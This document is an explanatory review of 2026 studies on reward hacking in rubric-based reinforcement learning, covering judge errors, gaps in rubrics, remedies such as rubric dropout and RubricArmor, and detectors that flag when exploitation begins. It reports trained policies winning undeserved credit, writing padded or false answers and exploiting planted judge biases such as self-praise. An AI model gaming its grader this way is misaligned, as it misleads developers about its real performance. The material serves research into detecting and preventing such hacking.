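When a language model checks responses against a rubric, training can go wrong because the checker makes mistakes or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the training judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same responses. On responses from the policy before this training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of scientific ones, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92 percent in each field.

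Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria for which the training judge had just begun to give credit. They defined the exploitation rate as

weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

Suppose the shop's judge newly credits a reply for offering the free repair (weight 1.0) and for explaining how to send the tablet in (weight 0.7). If the whole panel finds that the explanation is missing, the exploitation rate is 0.7/1.7, or 41 percent. The measure is cautious because a credit counts toward the rate only if all three judges reject it.

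| Training judge | Subject | Exploitation rate, start | Exploitation rate, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 39% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 63% | 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 15–21% throughout | |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 19–28% throughout | |

Late in training, the policy trained with the weak judge was therefore mostly learning how to get credit it didn't deserve. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on the medical questions. The strong judge's rate was much lower and didn't rise, but it never came close to zero.

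On the medical benchmark HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge reached its best score, 0.293, at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended, with a score of 0.316.

The team sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by the kind of mistake the judge had made. In 36 percent, the response met only some parts of a criterion that had several. In 35 percent, the judge gave credit for something the response had left unsaid. In the other 29 percent, the response covered the right topic but didn't make the specific point the criterion required. The weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but both made the three kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. These proportions also hardly changed during training, so the policy was repeating the same kinds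 of exploit more often.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar divergence on questions outside the training set. They trained Qwen3 policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, as the gold judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score on the hardest HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge kept rising, to 72 percent. The gap between the two judges' scores widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. On scientific questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak.

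### When the rubric leaves something out

A stronger judge doesn't help with a fault that no criterion covers. Mahmoud and colleagues took a policy trained on medical questions with the strong judge and compared its responses with the original policy's. When the panel of three models used the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8 percent of prompts. When it judged overall quality without a rubric, it preferred the original policy's response on 78.4 percent.

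On a scale from 1 to 7, the panel without rubrics rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness. It rated the policy lower on everything else, by 0.85 points for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The trained policy's responses were much longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

The content of the rubrics is a plausible explanation. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact or a warning, carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while those that require the judge to check whether a statement is true, or that forbid something, carried only 8.6 percent. Training raised the share of the first kind that responses met from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, but the share of the second kind fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could be wrong or too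 long.

These figures show a correlation, and the researchers didn't test whether rubrics with more prohibitions would prevent the decline. They also ran each configuration only once.

### The stronger judge is still a proxy

All these studies rely on a gold judge or a panel, which can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their panel's members agreed with human experts about as much as experts in similar studies agreed with one another. They tested this on ordinary responses, and a policy may later produce responses on which the panel is less reliable.

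Yang and colleagues therefore put little weight on the size of the gap between their two judges' scores and look at how it changes. If the gold judge is always 5 points too strict, its whole curve is 5 points too low, but this error can't make the curve turn downwards while the training judge's curve rises. Errors that change as the policy changes could. The researchers acknowledge this, and they also examined individual criteria and responses. When no remedy was applied, many responses late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

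A falling gold score is therefore fairly good evidence of a problem, provided other checks agree. It is harder to infer from a rising score that training is going well, because the Llama policy trained by Liu and colleagues got higher gold scores as it became useless.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* proposes a remedy that changes one line of the reward calculation. Each training step drops a random share f of the criteria for each prompt, always keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The judge still checks the full rubric in a single call, so the method requires no extra judging.

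The idea is that a policy can't rely on a shortcut that satisfies one particular criterion if that criterion often doesn't count. Let w_k be the weight of criterion k, and let δ_k be a response's verdict on it, 1 or 0, minus the average verdict for its group. With the full rubric, the response's unscaled lead over its group is u = Σ w_k δ_k. If each criterion drops out independently with probability f, the lead has

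mean (1 − f) · u and variance f(1 − f) · Σ w_k² δ_k²

GRPO's standardisation removes the factor 1 − f, leaving the added noise. Suppose two responses each lead their group by 1 point, one on a single criterion and the other on ten criteria worth 0.1 each. With f = 0.5, both leads average 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 0.16 for the second. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from the response that is better on many criteria. The researchers present this as an intuition, not a proven explanation of why the method works.

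The table shows the average gold score between steps 400 and 600 on questions from outside the training set.

| Policy, parameters | Subject | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
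| 1.7 billion | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest policy improved mainly on criteria that require substance. With 50 percent dropout, the share of scientific criteria about comparisons that it met rose from 42 to 56 percent, and the share of medical criteria about the patient's context rose from 31 to 44 percent. The share of communication criteria it met hardly changed.

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. On science, the largest policy lost 16.4 points from its peak with 50 percent dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. The peaks were similar, so a developer who could stop training at the right moment would gain much less from dropout. The best dropout rate varied with the size of the policy and the subject, and a rate of 60 percent did slightly worse than no dropout in the one setting where the team tried it. Each figure comes from a single training run.

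Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens dropout. If three criteria all require a clear structure and each is dropped independently half the time, all three are dropped together only 12.5 percent of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops the whole group at once, so the requirement disappears half the time. It gave higher gold scores than ordinary dropout in both subjects and at every model size. POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate a group's responses, scored 27.0 on the medical test, below the 28.2 from training without any remedy.

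### Repairing rubrics before training

Dropout leaves the rubric itself unchanged, so it can't add a missing criterion. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RubricArmor, a method that looks for such gaps before training starts. One language model writes a response that meets every criterion in the current rubric but has a serious fault. If a second model confirms the fault, a third revises the rubric. RubricArmor accepts the revision only if the faulty response no longer gets full marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted revision.

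For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only that the response names Paris. A response that names Paris but places it in Asia would get full marks. The repaired rubric also checks where the response places Paris.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. Rubrics that a language model wrote directly from the prompt picked the better response 70.1 percent of the time on average. The strongest earlier method reached 74.0 percent, and RubricArmor reached 77.1 percent. Accuracy fell to 71.7 percent when the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing a full response, so concrete examples seem to matter. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer, with the average number of criteria rising from 4.4 to 4.7 on one group of tests.

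The team then trained three small Qwen policies on rubrics for 2,000 WildChat prompts. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure, but its lead was often small. For the policy with 7 billion parameters, the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate rose from 28.9 percent before training to 32.4 percent with the best competing method and 33.6 percent with RubricArmor.

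RubricArmor led on every measure that corrects for length or style, which suggests that its lead didn't come simply from longer answers. The researchers call this indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking, because the scores come from trained policies and don't show whether or when a policy began to exploit its rubric. The method also depends on language models to detect faults. If none of them has information about the shop's terms, they will rate a false refund promise as good service, and the repair rounds won't add a criterion against it.

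### Detecting the problem during training

A developer who can't prevent exploitation may still be able to stop before it does much harm. Checking every response with a panel of strong judges is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues developed a signal that needs only the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sample ten responses per prompt, and compute

Δ = average of [log π(response | prompt) − log π(response | prompt and rubric)]

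per token. The value is normally negative, because these responses are more probable when the policy can see the rubric. It approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same way without seeing it.

In all four main runs, Δ peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak judge, Δ levelled off or fell when the panel's score stopped improving, whereas the judge's own score kept rising almost to the end and so didn't show when to stop training. But Δ measures progress on the rubric's criteria, so it can't be used to detect an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, Δ continued to improve even though the panel, judging without rubrics, preferred the original policy.

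To test a detector, one has to know when the exploitation began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, arranged this by adding a known bias to a judge:

training reward = ordinary judge's score + α · b

Here b is 1 if the response has a chosen feature, such as particular words or praise for itself, and 0 if not. With α set to 0.5, a Qwen3 policy with 4 billion parameters was trained in eight settings, pairing each of two datasets with each of four biases. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight. In the worst case on HealthBench, it scored 36.1 after training with the biased judge, compared with 47.4 with the ordinary judge and 42.8 before training.

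Exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It usually began earlier when the feature was already at least about as common in good responses as in bad ones. When the feature appeared mainly in bad responses, ordinary training worked against it at first. In both runs with a bias towards self-praise, the odds of self-praise early on were only a little over half as high in good responses as in bad ones, and exploitation began after step 450. A short trial run could therefore miss a bias that the model would exploit in a full run.

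The team's detector is a language-model agent that reads the training log, which contains prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores. It isn't told which bias the judge has. It compares early and late responses, proposes a shortcut that the policy may have learned, and searches for the step where the shortcut became common. Across the six runs, the better version's estimate of this step was off from the reference by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed the problem in three of the six runs.

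These tests used one artificial bias at a time, and the policy exploited it in every run, so the results don't show how often false alarms occur. The agent reports a problem but does not fix it, so the developer has to return to an earlier version of the policy and correct the judge or the rubric.
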